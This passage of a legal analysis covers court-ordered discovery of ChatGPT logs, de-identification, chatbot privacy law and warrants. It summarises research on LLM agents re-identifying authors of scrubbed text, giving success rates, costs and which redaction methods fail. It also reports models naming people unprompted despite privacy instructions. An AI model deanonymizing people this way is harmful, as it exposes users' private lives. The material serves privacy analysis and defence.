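Wang's November 7 order in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* directed OpenAI to hand over all 20 million conversations. She wrote that OpenAI had not explained why the protective order and the company's "exhaustive" de-identification did not protect users. She also cited *Concord*, where the court had directed Anthropic to produce its entire sample.

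The two sides read *Concord* differently because it involved two rulings. In May 2025, Judge van Keulen decided how large the sample should be, and in August she ruled on how the publishers would review it. OpenAI had relied on the May ruling when arguing for a smaller sample. In a November 12 letter, the News Plaintiffs (2025) quoted OpenAI's lawyer calling *Concord* the "most pertinent and relevant" case, and noted that Latham & Watkins represented both OpenAI and Anthropic. They argued that OpenAI could not rely on the case for the size of the sample and then reject it on production.

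In its reply of November 14, OpenAI (2025) said that it had cited *Concord* only on sample size. Anthropic had volunteered to produce its sample without filtering for relevance, so Judge van Keulen never had to decide whether a court could compel unfiltered production over an objection. OpenAI also stressed that each *Concord* record was a single prompt-and-answer pair, whereas a ChatGPT conversation usually contains several. The 20 million conversations therefore reveal far more than four times as much as the 5 million pairs.

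OpenAI reads *Concord* correctly. The May dispute was about the margin of error, and the sentence Judge Wang quoted from the August ruling concerned the publishers' need for privacy while reviewing the sample, not the privacy of Claude's users. Judge van Keulen did acknowledge users' privacy interest in May, and she let Anthropic mark every record confidential because reviewing and redacting each one would be "impractical if not impossible". *Concord* therefore gives some support for protecting users through confidentiality rules, but little for the idea that a court has rejected filtering.

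OpenAI complained, fairly, that the two-page November order did not discuss relevance or proportionality. Judge Wang addressed both on December 2, when she refused to reconsider the order. She held that conversations reproducing the plaintiffs' works in whole or part were relevant to their claims, and that those showing "other user activity" were relevant to OpenAI's defenses. She called users' privacy concerns "sincere" but found the burden minimal, because the sample had shrunk from tens of billions to 20 million, OpenAI was de-identifying it, and a protective order was in place. Two days later she ordered OpenAI to give the same conversations to the authors, who had not filed their own motion for them.

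### Whether conversations that copy nothing are relevant

OpenAI objected to Judge Stein that nearly all of the sample was unrelated to the case. In its updated brief of December 10, OpenAI (2025) used the plaintiffs' own estimate to argue that more than 99.99 percent of the conversations had no specific relevance to their works. It relied on *SEC v. Rajaratnam* (2010), in which the federal appeals court in New York overturned an order to disclose thousands of wiretapped conversations because the judge had not limited it to relevant ones. The court added that a protective order did not solve the problem because the other side would still see the conversations. OpenAI also cited *Nichols v. Noom* (2021), in which a judge in the same district made the plaintiffs use search terms to find relevant chats with a weight-loss app.

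The 99.99 percent figure is weaker evidence than OpenAI claimed, because it comes from an estimate used to calculate a sample size, not from a count of relevant ChatGPT conversations. The plaintiffs' expert had estimated how often answers would contain the plaintiffs' content, and the upper estimate was 0.006 percent. Chen had used the same number as an assumption about requests for lyrics, and the parties in *Concord* had adopted it.

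The plaintiffs denied conceding anything. They cited OpenAI research that put 14 to 24 percent of ChatGPT use in a category for seeking information, which includes current events and recipes, the kind of material they publish. OpenAI replied that asking "how to poach an egg" does not make a conversation relevant to their claims. That example is weak because the plaintiffs publish recipes, but their figure is also too broad because the category includes questions about health and astronomy.

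Judge Wang's reasoning depends on the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market for the original. If a reader asks ChatGPT about an election, gets a good summary and never opens a newspaper, the conversation may be evidence that ChatGPT replaces the news, even if no sentence matches an article. Millions of conversations about computer code would be evidence against that. A fair estimate of how much ChatGPT substitutes for newspapers requires both kinds, and OpenAI planned to argue that most use has nothing to do with the plaintiffs.

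Judge Stein affirmed both orders on January 5, 2026. According to Lee, he found that Judge Wang had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance, and he distinguished the wiretap case, *Rajaratnam*, because ChatGPT users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI. That distinction has some force, since the people on the wiretaps did not know they were being recorded. But submitting a conversation about an illness voluntarily does not make it less private, and few users could have expected a newspaper's lawyers to read it. A stronger reason to distinguish *Rajaratnam* is that the appeals court there was protecting irrelevant conversations. The comparison fails if every conversation in the sample bears on fair use, so the privacy ruling depends heavily on the relevance ruling.

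### The narrower method and what it would miss

OpenAI's other main objection was that the plaintiffs could get what they needed without reading everything. On October 30 it proposed three tools. Search terms would find conversations that mentioned a publisher or its articles. N-gram matching, which looks for identical runs of words, would find copied passages. Classifiers, programs that sort conversations by subject, would measure how often people use ChatGPT for news and other purposes. OpenAI would hand over the matching conversations and report only statistics about the rest. At the plaintiffs' estimated rates, they would have received between 200 and 1,200 conversations.

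Each tool would miss some relevant conversations. A search for a newspaper's name misses answers that never mention the newspaper, a serious gap here because the plaintiffs also allege that ChatGPT removes the information identifying a work's source. N-gram matching would find much of the verbatim text that a name search misses, but not a close paraphrase, a translation or a summary that serves as a substitute for the article. Requiring a long match also misses short excerpts, while allowing a short one returns common phrases. A classifier may put a conversation in the wrong category, and the plaintiffs could check for errors only by reading conversations it had sorted.

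The plaintiffs also objected that negotiating search terms would reveal their lawyers' strategy. The objection was weak, because lawyers routinely negotiate search terms, and the parties had already used n-gram searches to examine OpenAI's training data. Judge Wang had also told the parties in May to use classifiers and other "non-content information" for the API logs.

As a reasonable middle course, OpenAI could have searched all 20 million conversations for copied text and handed over a random, unfiltered sample of perhaps 200,000. Verbatim copying is rare, so measuring it takes a very large sample, but a computer can search for it without showing anyone the other conversations. Broad patterns of use are common, so a small sample is enough to measure them. If 20 percent of conversations involve seeking information, a random sample of 200,000 would measure that share to within about 0.2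 percentage points. The unfiltered sample would also have let the plaintiffs check the classifiers. Neither method would have reliably found rare paraphrases and summaries of the plaintiffs' articles.

Judge Stein did not need to decide whether such a plan would have been better. Belanger (2026), in *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*, reported that he found OpenAI had cited no case requiring a judge to choose the least burdensome method. He wrote that Judge Wang did not have to explain why she rejected the search proposal, because she had adequately explained why she ordered the whole sample. OpenAI had cited Rule 26(b)(2)(C), which requires a judge to limit discovery that a party can get "from some other source" with less burden. But OpenAI was proposing another way of searching the same source, so the rule's text only partly supports its argument. The general duty of proportionality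 was a better basis, but Judge Stein deferred to Judge Wang, the magistrate judge, on that question.

Microsoft faced a similar demand over its assistant, Copilot. By early January 2026 it had agreed to share 8.1 million logs, according to Belanger, and the news plaintiffs were asking the court to order it to hand them over immediately.

### The 88 million earlier conversations

On March 9, 2026, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more "reservoirs" of logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million, and to agree with the plaintiffs on how to de-identify them (order quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes*, 2026). According to *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026), the logs had only recently come to light, and the judge left the privacy terms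 to a confidential settlement conference that Friday.

These logs predate a filter that OpenAI introduced to block regurgitation of books and news articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). They are therefore more useful for finding copied passages than the 20 million conversations, which extend to late 2024, but they are a poor guide to the average rate of copying over ChatGPT's whole history. If none of the logs overlap, the two orders cover 108 million conversations, close to the 120 million the plaintiffs had sought in July 2025.

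The same order gave the plaintiffs parts of a journal kept by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The journal had surfaced in Elon Musk's separate suit against Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. Judge Wang said she would explain her reasons in a later opinion. She put off deciding whether to sanction OpenAI.

### Requests the courts refused

Plaintiffs do not always get everything they request, even from a company they are suing. *Music Publishers Denied Anthropic User Info In AI Case* (Eslinger, 2025) reports that in August 2025 the *Concord* court refused to give the publishers the names of people who had used Claude to get lyrics. The judge was not persuaded that the infringement case required the names. Records of what users asked and what Claude answered could show copying without identifying anyone.

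Courts are even more reluctant when the evidence belongs to a company outside the case. In three suits against Meta, authors and publishers subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for evidence on how well their models write literary content, their efforts to license books, and the software they used to download files by torrent, a method of sharing files between users' computers. Magistrate Judge Hixson denied the requests in full on September 10, 2026, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge denies bid by authors and publishers suing Meta* (2026). He found no proven link between other companies' models and Meta's fair use defense. He held the licensing evidence irrelevant under *Kadrey*, in which Judge Chhabria had ruled that authors could not count lost licensing fees for AI training as market harm. He also found that the plaintiffs' expert could test the torrent software without other companies'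 records.

The order also records the two companies' claims about their own conduct, which the judge did not test. OpenAI said its use of shadow libraries in training was very limited and happened years ago. Anthropic said it had used text from the pirated collections at issue in *Bartz* to train only early research models, never a publicly available version of Claude.

AI companies have also sought evidence about the plaintiffs' own use of AI. In 2024, OpenAI asked the Times for records of its use of other companies' AI tools, its own AI products and its public positions on the technology, according to MediaPost's *Court Denies Move By OpenAI To Force Disclosures*. Judge Wang refused the request that November, writing that the case was "not a referendum on the benefits of Gen AI" (quoted in SDNY Blog's *Magistrate Judge Wang*). She compared OpenAI to a video game maker that is sued for infringement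 and demands the gaming history of the copyright owner's employees. Judge Stein upheld the refusal in May 2025.

Judge Wang refused that September to order production of the logs from ChatExplorer, the Times's AI tool, because fair use concerns what the defendant did with the copyrighted works, not what the Times's staff do with AI. Reviewing the logs would also have taken three months and cost nearly $1 million, according to Mealey's *Magistrate Judge Won't Order Production Of NYT's AI Chat Usage* (2025), or about $12 for each of the 82,150 logs.

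OpenAI used this ruling to challenge the order for 20 million conversations, asking why the Times could keep its own logs private when people outside the lawsuit could not. The judge's two rulings are consistent, because she found the 20 million conversations relevant and the Times's logs irrelevant. But OpenAI had a serious argument that the Times's logs were relevant too, since they might show a news organization benefiting from the models it says harm journalism. OpenAI's objection to the September ruling was still pending in December 2025.

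The work-product rule ordinarily keeps material prepared for litigation from the other side, but plaintiffs lose this protection more easily when they use their own AI tests as evidence. In May 2025, Judge van Keulen applied the rule to prompts that the music publishers' investigators had tried but the publishers had not relied on in court, and refused to order their disclosure. The publishers had already produced 4,659 prompt-output pairs they did rely on. Anthropic also wanted the failed attempts, arguing that the successes would mean little if they had taken hundreds of tries.

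By December the publishers had put their investigation at issue, and the judge changed course. She ordered them to produce every prompt and answer from the investigation they conducted after filing suit, "negative as well as positive", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Split decision* (2025). Anthropic also obtained the total number of prompts from before and after the suit was filed, so it can calculate how often the investigators' attempts succeeded.

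## De-identification: protecting users whose conversations are evidence

Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations partly because the company would first de-identify them. OpenAI told the court that de-identification removed too little to protect users, while the news plaintiffs complained that OpenAI had removed so much that they could not use the logs.

### What de-identification does

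De-identifying a conversation means removing names and other details that could reveal who wrote it. The goal is anonymity, where nobody can connect the text to its author. A de-identified conversation may not be anonymous, because a reader might still identify the author using other information they know or can look up.

De-identification also differs from redaction for relevance, in which a lawyer removes material unrelated to the case, whether or not it identifies anyone. A protective order leaves the text unchanged but limits who can read it and how they can use it. If a user asked ChatGPT about a miscarriage without naming anyone, de-identification would leave the question in place, redaction for relevance would remove it, and a protective order would let the newspapers' lawyers read it but not publish it.

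### How a company scrubs a conversation

The company first has to find the identifiers. Email addresses, telephone numbers and Social Security numbers have fixed formats, so a program can search for those patterns. Names and places are harder, since "Jordan" may be a person or a country. For these, companies use named-entity recognition, software trained on labeled text to classify a word by the words around it. Microsoft's Presidio is a widely used free example.

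The program then deletes each identifier or replaces it with a general label, such as NAME, or a code. If the same identifier always gets the same code, a reader can see that two passages concern the same person. One common kind of code is a hash, a string computed from the original identifier. The same identifier always gives the same hash, but a reader can't easily recover the identifier from it. Account and conversation numbers are usually in separate fields from the text, and the company can delete or hash those too.

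OpenAI told Judge Stein that its process removes names, contact information and numeric identifiers. In a sworn declaration of August 2025, its witness Vincent Monaco estimated that scrubbing 20 million conversations would take three to four weeks, with one engineer spending a fifth of each working day on it. The News Plaintiffs (2026) quote the declaration in their motion for sanctions and allege that OpenAI already held a larger scrubbed dataset.

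Consider an invented message, in which a user is asking for advice:

> I'm Dana Whitlock, a vet in Harlan Mills, Ohio. I took over the practice from my father. The barn roof came down in the big storm, the same week I won my school board seat by nine votes. My epilepsy is back and I haven't told the licensing board. Do I have to?

A name detector would redact "Dana Whitlock" and "Harlan Mills, Ohio" but probably nothing else, because the remaining words are ordinary. But someone who searches for a vet elected to a school board by nine votes may well find a local news report. The storm damage and the father's practice would confirm the match, and the searcher would then know the name of someone who is hiding a medical condition from a regulator.

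Details that seem harmless on their own quickly narrow down who wrote a conversation. A detail true of one American in a thousand reduces the candidates from about 340 million to 340,000. Three such details, if unrelated, would fit an expected 0.34 people by chance, so a person who fits all three is probably the author.

### The 19 billion redactions

OpenAI delivered the sample on December 15, 2025, after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions. At a hearing on January 15, Judge Wang called the volume "frankly mindboggling" (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says*). Using a figure of 15.4 million logs, she put the average at more than a thousand redactions per log, though the average across all 20 million logs would be about 950.

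OpenAI, which had described the redactions as "intentionally robust", told her that it had "augmented" its usual tool. According to the transcript that the News Plaintiffs quote, she replied that the company had fought for months over the logs and then added layers of redaction "to the point that the data is unusable".

The plaintiffs, who include the publishers of the *Orlando Sentinel* and the *San Jose Mercury News*, objected through their lawyer that OpenAI had redacted even the user's city. *As OpenAI and Microsoft Are Sued by NYT Even Locations of Users* (Lee, 2026) reports that the lawyer asked OpenAI to start over and redact only Social Security numbers. That would have left users' names and home addresses in the text, with only the protective order to keep them confidential. Judge Wang told the parties to solve the problem by January 22.

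OpenAI produced a less redacted version that day, a week before fact discovery closed. The plaintiffs say it still masks many of their web domains and names, hampering their searches. OpenAI's tool also hashed the conversation identifiers, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs*, a news aggregator's summary of the filings. If so, the plaintiffs would have had trouble matching the conversations they received to the ones they had chosen.

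A scrubbing tool can easily destroy this kind of evidence in normal use. A name detector classifies a reporter's byline as a person, a newspaper as an organization, and a link to an article as a web address that might identify someone. But these details show where ChatGPT's answer came from. Because the plaintiffs accuse ChatGPT of removing them, a reader who finds an article without a byline in a log must be able to tell whether ChatGPT omitted the byline or the scrubbing tool deleted it.

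Masks also interfere with the search for copied text. A program that looks for 30 identical words in a row would find a copied passage of 50 words. If the scrubbing tool masks the 25th word, the remaining runs of 24 and 25 words are too short for the program to detect. At about a thousand masks per conversation, few long runs would survive unless the conversations were very long.

OpenAI could have avoided much of this by exempting a list of the plaintiffs' names, domains and reporters from de-identification. A newspaper's title does little to identify the user who asked for it. Users' cities are a harder case, because a city helps identify someone and is less useful as evidence.

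### How the courts weighed users' privacy

OpenAI argued that disclosure could harm users' privacy in two ways. Someone might work out who wrote a conversation, or might read a user's secrets without learning the user's name. OpenAI submitted two sworn declarations about the second harm and says the plaintiffs never rebutted them. Its witnesses explained that the company had not designed its de-identification process to remove medical details, finances, trading strategies or confidential source code that did not directly identify anyone.

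OpenAI's legal argument relied mainly on *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, the wiretap case in which the appeals court overturned an unfiltered disclosure order. The wiretaps had recorded hundreds of people who were not accused of anything. OpenAI also quoted a 1987 decision of the same court, which said that protecting people absent from a case "rests heavily upon the shoulders of the trial judge".

Judge Wang had found support in *Nichols v. Noom*, a case about a weight-loss app, because the judge there considered the protective order sufficient protection for chats found with search terms. OpenAI answered that the Noom users belonged to the proposed class on whose behalf the plaintiffs were suing, while ChatGPT's users had no stake in a dispute between newspapers and an AI company. This distinction is fair and makes *Noom* weak authority for producing unfiltered chats.

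According to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), Judge Stein distinguished *Rajaratnam* on two grounds when he affirmed the orders on January 5. ChatGPT users had disclosed their conversations voluntarily, and the wiretaps in *Rajaratnam* were potentially illegal, whereas nobody disputed OpenAI's right to keep its logs. The second ground is stronger. A court has good reason to hold back recordings that may come from an unlawful search, and that reason doesn't apply to ChatGPT logs. But the appeals court in *Rajaratnam* was also worried about exposing innocent people's irrelevant conversations, and that worry doesn't depend on how anyone obtained them.

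Both judges relied on three safeguards: the smaller sample, de-identification and the protective order. When Judge Stein ruled, OpenAI had produced only the heavily redacted version. Ten days later Judge Wang told the company to redact less, which left users with less protection than that version had given them.

### Experiments on re-identification

Researchers have tested de-identification by giving scrubbed text to a language model, usually one that can search the web, and asking it to name the author.

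Several teams have studied the 1,250 partly redacted interviews with professionals about their use of AI that Anthropic published in December 2025. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined 24 of the interviews with scientists and linked six to specific published works, in some cases identifying the interviewee. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, ran their own system on 33 of the scientists and judged that it named nine correctly and two wrongly. Nobody outside Anthropic has a list of who the interviewees were, so both counts rest on the researchers' own checking.

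Lermen and colleagues tested the system on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so the correct answers were known. They summarized each user's posts and removed names, handles and personal links, but left institutions and interests. The system identified 226 users correctly (67 percent) and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 each. The result probably overstates the danger to most people, as the researchers acknowledge, because users who link to their LinkedIn pages are not trying to hide.

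The amount of text also matters. In a separate test, Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' film discussions into two profiles and tried to match them. When tuned so that 90 percent of its matches were correct, the system matched 3.1 percent of users whose two profiles shared one film and 48.1 percent of those whose profiles shared ten or more.

*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested 15 model setups on 822 synthetic interviews written around facts about real people who had identified themselves on Reddit. The five best setups named the right person in 47 to 48 percent of the interviews. Three models with downloadable weights did so in 15 to 28 percent without web search, using only what they had learned in training. When the six strongest setups with web access reported high confidence, they were right 89 to 97 percent of the time, so an attacker could discard the doubtful answers and trust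 most of the rest.

Masking names often fails to prevent re-identification. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) took 53 of the Anthropic interviews that a model could trace by searching. After they masked the text with Presidio, models still identified 26 to 40 of the 53, depending on the model. When a language model also rewrote the revealing details, the number fell to between zero and seven.

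Wen and Li compared several treatments on 143 of their synthetic interviews, each of which at least one model had already identified. The last column of the table averages results across 12 model setups.

| Treatment of the text | Characters changed | Interviews identified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Mask names and similar entities | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Mask names, then paraphrase | 1.50% | 45.9% |
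| Mask passages that a trained model flags as useful to an attacker | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| Replace true details with plausible false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

With names masked, at least one setup still succeeded on 85.3 percent of the interviews.

Several of the better treatments would be unacceptable in a lawsuit. Inserting false details would corrupt the record. Paraphrasing would show the judge words that nobody typed and erase the word-for-word matches that the plaintiffs are looking for. Masking selected passages is more suitable, and it required changing under 3 percent of the text. The evidence of copying is mostly in ChatGPT's answers and the personal details are mostly in users' prompts, so OpenAI could have masked prompts more heavily. But answers also repeat what users say about themselves, and a prompt may show that a user asked for a particular article.

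### How far the safeguards protect the 20 million

The experiments do not give a re-identification rate for ChatGPT conversations. The closest figure comes from Wen and Li, who searched all 1,250 Anthropic interviews and verified likely matches for 43, or 3.4 percent. At that rate, the sample would contain 680,000 identifiable conversations. This is surely far too high, because people use about 800 words to describe their working lives in the synthetic interviews that Wen and Li modeled on the real ones, while many ChatGPT users only want a recipe or a repaired line of code. If one conversation in a hundred were as revealing as an interview (a guess), about 6,800 would be identifiable.

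The small size of the sample protects users in two ways. It contains about one in every 3,000 of OpenAI's stored records, so a user with 100 stored conversations had roughly a 3 percent chance of having any included, and a user with 1,000 had about a 28 percent chance. Those who were included would usually have only one conversation in the sample, and an attacker could learn far less from that than from a full history. This second protection depends on OpenAI not labeling all of a user's conversations with the same code.

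In 2006, America Online published the searches of 650,000 people. It had replaced each name with a number but made the mistake of keeping each person's searches together, and two New York Times reporters traced one of the users. OpenAI cited the episode to Judge Stein.

The judges' reliance on sample size became harder to defend, though, when Judge Wang added the 88 million earlier conversations two months after Judge Stein affirmed the orders. As OpenAI had already argued, a smaller sample is "cold comfort" to the people whose conversations are in it.

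The protective order is the most important safeguard because it keeps the conversations away from people with a reason to identify the users who wrote them. The newspapers suing OpenAI gain nothing by naming its users. The main danger is a leak, since several law firms and their experts now have copies. A judge could punish whoever was responsible but could not make the conversations private again. At the cost Lermen and colleagues reported, running their system on every conversation would take $20 million to $80 million, but an attacker could first filter cheaply for the most revealing conversations and pay to search only those.

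A leaked copy would become more dangerous as models get better at identifying people. GPT-4.1 Mini, a small model from April 2025, identified 42.0 percent of Wen and Li's 143 interviews with web search. GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 95.1 percent at its highest reasoning setting. OpenAI finished scrubbing the sample six months before GPT-5.6 Terra came out.

An expert could also identify someone by accident. Wen and Li cite research in which models identified people during ordinary analysis without being asked. Telling a model to respect privacy only partly prevents this. In Wen and Li's tests, such an instruction cut the average rate of successful identification from 75.1 to 21.6 percent, but in 37 percent of the responses that withheld a name, the model had already found it by searching. A court could forbid experts to run the logs through any model with web access, but that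 would not have stopped the three models that named people from memory.

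## Conversations of a known person: injury suits, warrants and privilege

The judges who ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations relied partly on the removal of users' names. Other requests seek the chats of a particular person. For example, parents want to know what a chatbot told their son, or a prosecutor wants to see what a suspect asked it about his defense. Removing names cannot protect these users, because their chats are useful as evidence only if the court and the parties know whose they are.

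### Ways to obtain one person's chats

| Route | Who can use it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Request to the user | The user's opponent in a civil suit | Privilege and work product |
| Request to the AI company as a party | Someone suing the company | Confidentiality claims and possibly the Stored Communications Act |
| Subpoena to the AI company as an outsider | A party to any civil suit | The same Act, and the user's own objections |
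| Search warrant | Police and prosecutors | A judge must find probable cause |

The simplest way to get a user's chat logs is usually to request them from the user. Rule 34 covers documents in a party's "possession, custody, or control", and Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) argues that a user who can log in and export a chat history has control of it. The article relies on two older cases. In *Flagg v. City of Detroit* (2008), the court ordered the city to authorize the release of text messages held by its pager company, because the city had a right to request them. In *Al Noaimi v. Zaid* (2012), a Kansas federal court made a litigant consent to disclosure by his email provider.

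A litigant can subpoena OpenAI without suing it. OpenAI (2026) accepts civil subpoenas only if they come from one of two California courts or if a California court has adopted them from another state. It asks for details that identify the account, such as an email address, and notifies the user where the law allows. It may object if the litigant has not first tried to get the chats from the opponent.

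### Who held the logs in the injury suits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents then found his long conversations with ChatGPT about suicide, according to Futurism, and sued OpenAI in August. Both sides therefore had copies of the central evidence before discovery began. In its November answer, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company argued that his full chat history, including his account of suicidal thoughts years before he used ChatGPT, showed that the product did not cause his death.

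Storyboard18's *OpenAI under fire for seeking guest list of teen suicide victim's memorial* (2025), citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI asked the family in *Raine v. OpenAI* for a list of everyone who attended the boy's memorial, along with photographs, videos and eulogies. The family's lawyers called this "intentional harassment". OpenAI disputes the cause of his death, so it has a legitimate interest in finding friends who knew his state of mind before he used ChatGPT. But it could have asked his parents to name those friends, and the eulogies would be poor evidence of why he died.

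Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in Connecticut in August 2025. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. In the publicly available chats, ChatGPT endorsed his beliefs that his mother was monitoring him and had tried to poison him, but none of those chats discuss killing her or himself (Fortune, 2025). The estate alleges that OpenAI refused to provide the full history. The family recovered only some of the chats and believes that the recent ones may show how ChatGPT pushed him to violence, according to dev.ua's *OpenAI refuses to release full ChatGPT chat history after user commits suicide*. Particle.news' *Estate Sues OpenAI and Microsoft* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI cited a separate confidentiality agreement. It also cites Ars Technica's finding that OpenAI had no clear policy on a dead user's data.

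Adams was not the user, so her estate had no account to log into and could not consent to disclosure. Soelberg's estate is better placed because the highest court of Massachusetts held in *Ajemian v. Yahoo* (2017) that the Stored Communications Act lets a dead user's personal representative consent to the disclosure of emails. His estate has brought a separate federal suit, and in April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss it over the family's state-court suit, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. By suing OpenAI, each estate also gained the right to request the logs under the court's discovery rules.

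Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, faced a similar complaint. Megan Garcia, who sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that it had withheld his final messages as confidential trade secrets. Trade secrecy is a weak claim for the text of a conversation, because the company had already shown that text to its user. Character.AI agreed to settle her case in January 2026.

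The suits over the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, raised the question of who else may read the logs. Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed eight people there and then herself. OpenAI had banned her account in June 2025, but she opened another. Survivors and the provincial government are suing the company for negligence in a California federal court. According to *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026), the plaintiffs already had her conversations and planned to quote them at length in amended complaints, but OpenAI wanted them kept under seal.

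On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled that OpenAI had not shown compelling reasons for secrecy and ordered the release of the documents on December 8. She called the blanket request for secrecy "particularly inappropriate" because the press had already revealed many of the chats, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Advice on making weapons and explosives stays sealed for now. She refused to redact possible sexual content involving a minor because ChatGPT's replies to a user who said she was a struggling minor are a central issue in the suits.

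OpenAI has also asked British Columbia's Supreme Court to review an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents related to the same shooting, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more injury suits against OpenAI, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

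### Whether the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots

Judge Corley also rejected an argument under the Stored Communications Act that could affect every civil request to an AI company. The Act, a 1986 federal law, bars companies that carry or store the public's electronic messages from disclosing their contents. It makes exceptions for warrants and user consent but not for civil lawsuits, so courts have blocked civil subpoenas to AOL and, in *Crispin v. Christian Audigier* (2010), to Facebook and MySpace. The Act also applies to companies that are themselves being sued. In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2008), the judge found no exception for civil discovery in a suit against Google's video service.

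The Act protects messages held by electronic communication services, which let users send or receive messages, and by remote computing services, which store or process data for the public. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) argues that AI companies fall into at least one of these categories, and that both prompts and answers are the "contents" of electronic communications. She notes that courts have treated traffic between a person's browser and a website as communication for more than 20 years, even though only a computer is at the other end.

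Colorado Lawyer also concludes that the Act probably applies. As further support, it cites *Frank v. Gaos*, a class action over Google search queries, but that case adds little because it ended in a settlement, which decides no legal question.

Opponents have two serious replies based on the statute's text. First, the statute permits disclosure with the consent of a message's "addressee or intended recipient", and the intended recipient of a prompt is arguably OpenAI itself. Second, courts have doubted that every interactive website is a provider. In a 2005 privacy suit against JetBlue, a federal court in New York held that taking bookings online did not make the airline a provider. ChatGPT is more like JetBlue's website than an email service in one respect, which is that the user writes to the company's own system rather than through it to someone else.

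The other reply is that the Act protects data at a remote computing service only if the company holds it solely to provide storage or processing, and has no authority to read it for other purposes. Keeping chats to improve the model therefore weighs against protection, at least for users who let OpenAI train on their chats, though Colorado Lawyer counts it as a reason to treat OpenAI as such a service. A business customer whose contract forbids training would have a stronger claim to protection.

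No court has settled the matter. Colorado Lawyer had found no reported decision on chatbots when it published in mid-2026. Alpha Tech Lending subpoenaed OpenAI for the ChatGPT records of Alpha Tech Lending's former president, John Recchio. On June 4, a New York state judge, Rhonda Fischer, quashed the subpoena because the chats were his preparation for the lawsuit, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026). Alpha Tech Lending plans to appeal. Judge Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applied to ChatGPT, but she was deciding whether to seal documents, and OpenAI had to justify secrecy. A company resisting a subpoena could still win with a fuller argument.

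If the Act covers ChatGPT, it also casts doubt on the order for 20 million conversations, because removing users' names from messages does not remove the contents.

### Warrants and the number of government requests

Police can get chats from the company with a warrant whether or not the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots. In 2025, a Homeland Security agent in Maine obtained one for an OpenAI account in a child exploitation investigation. The agent did not know who the suspect was but knew a prompt the person had entered and the answer ChatGPT gave. Pfefferkorn notes that the agent's affidavit cited the Act, which suggests that the government considers OpenAI subject to it, but she concedes that the agent may have copied the wording from a template. The FBI has also used a warrant to get a known suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot, but that warrant is sealed, so the law it cited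 is not public.

The Maine warrant sought one account, but a company that can find a person from a prompt can presumably list everyone who typed something similar. Police made similar use of Google's location records to identify phones near a crime. These requests grew to more than a quarter of the warrants Google received in the United States, and Google eventually changed how it stored the data so that it could no longer comply. Pfefferkorn urges AI companies to refuse overbroad requests from the start. OpenAI requires police to identify the accounts they want, and discloses what users wrote only in response to a warrant or its equivalent. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) makes an exception for emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury.

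The table gives the number of requests OpenAI received. The figures come from two editions of its *Report on Government Requests for User Data* and, for 2026, from its *Trust & transparency*. Non-content requests are for details such as a name, an email address or payment records. Content requests are for what users typed or uploaded and what the model answered.

| Period | Non-content | Content | Emergency |
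|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

Both main categories grew about elevenfold in 18 months. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests, covering 84 accounts. These numbers are small for a product with hundreds of millions of users, but they undercount official access to chats because they exclude national security demands, which OpenAI is allowed to report only as a range (0 to 249 for that half-year), and chats that police find on a suspect's own devices.

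### When chats are privileged

Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, was charged in October 2025 with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. When FBI agents searched his home, they seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude. He had created them to work out a defense after learning that he was a target of the investigation, and had later given them to his lawyers, who had not told him to use Claude.

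Attorney-client privilege or the work-product rule might have protected the documents. The privilege applies only to communications made for the purpose of legal advice, while the work-product rule covers preparation for a lawsuit even if it never reached a lawyer. Work-product protection is weakest for facts and strongest for a lawyer's opinions and strategy. A client usually loses attorney-client privilege by sharing the communication with an outsider, but work product generally loses its protection only if it goes to an opponent or is likely to reach one.

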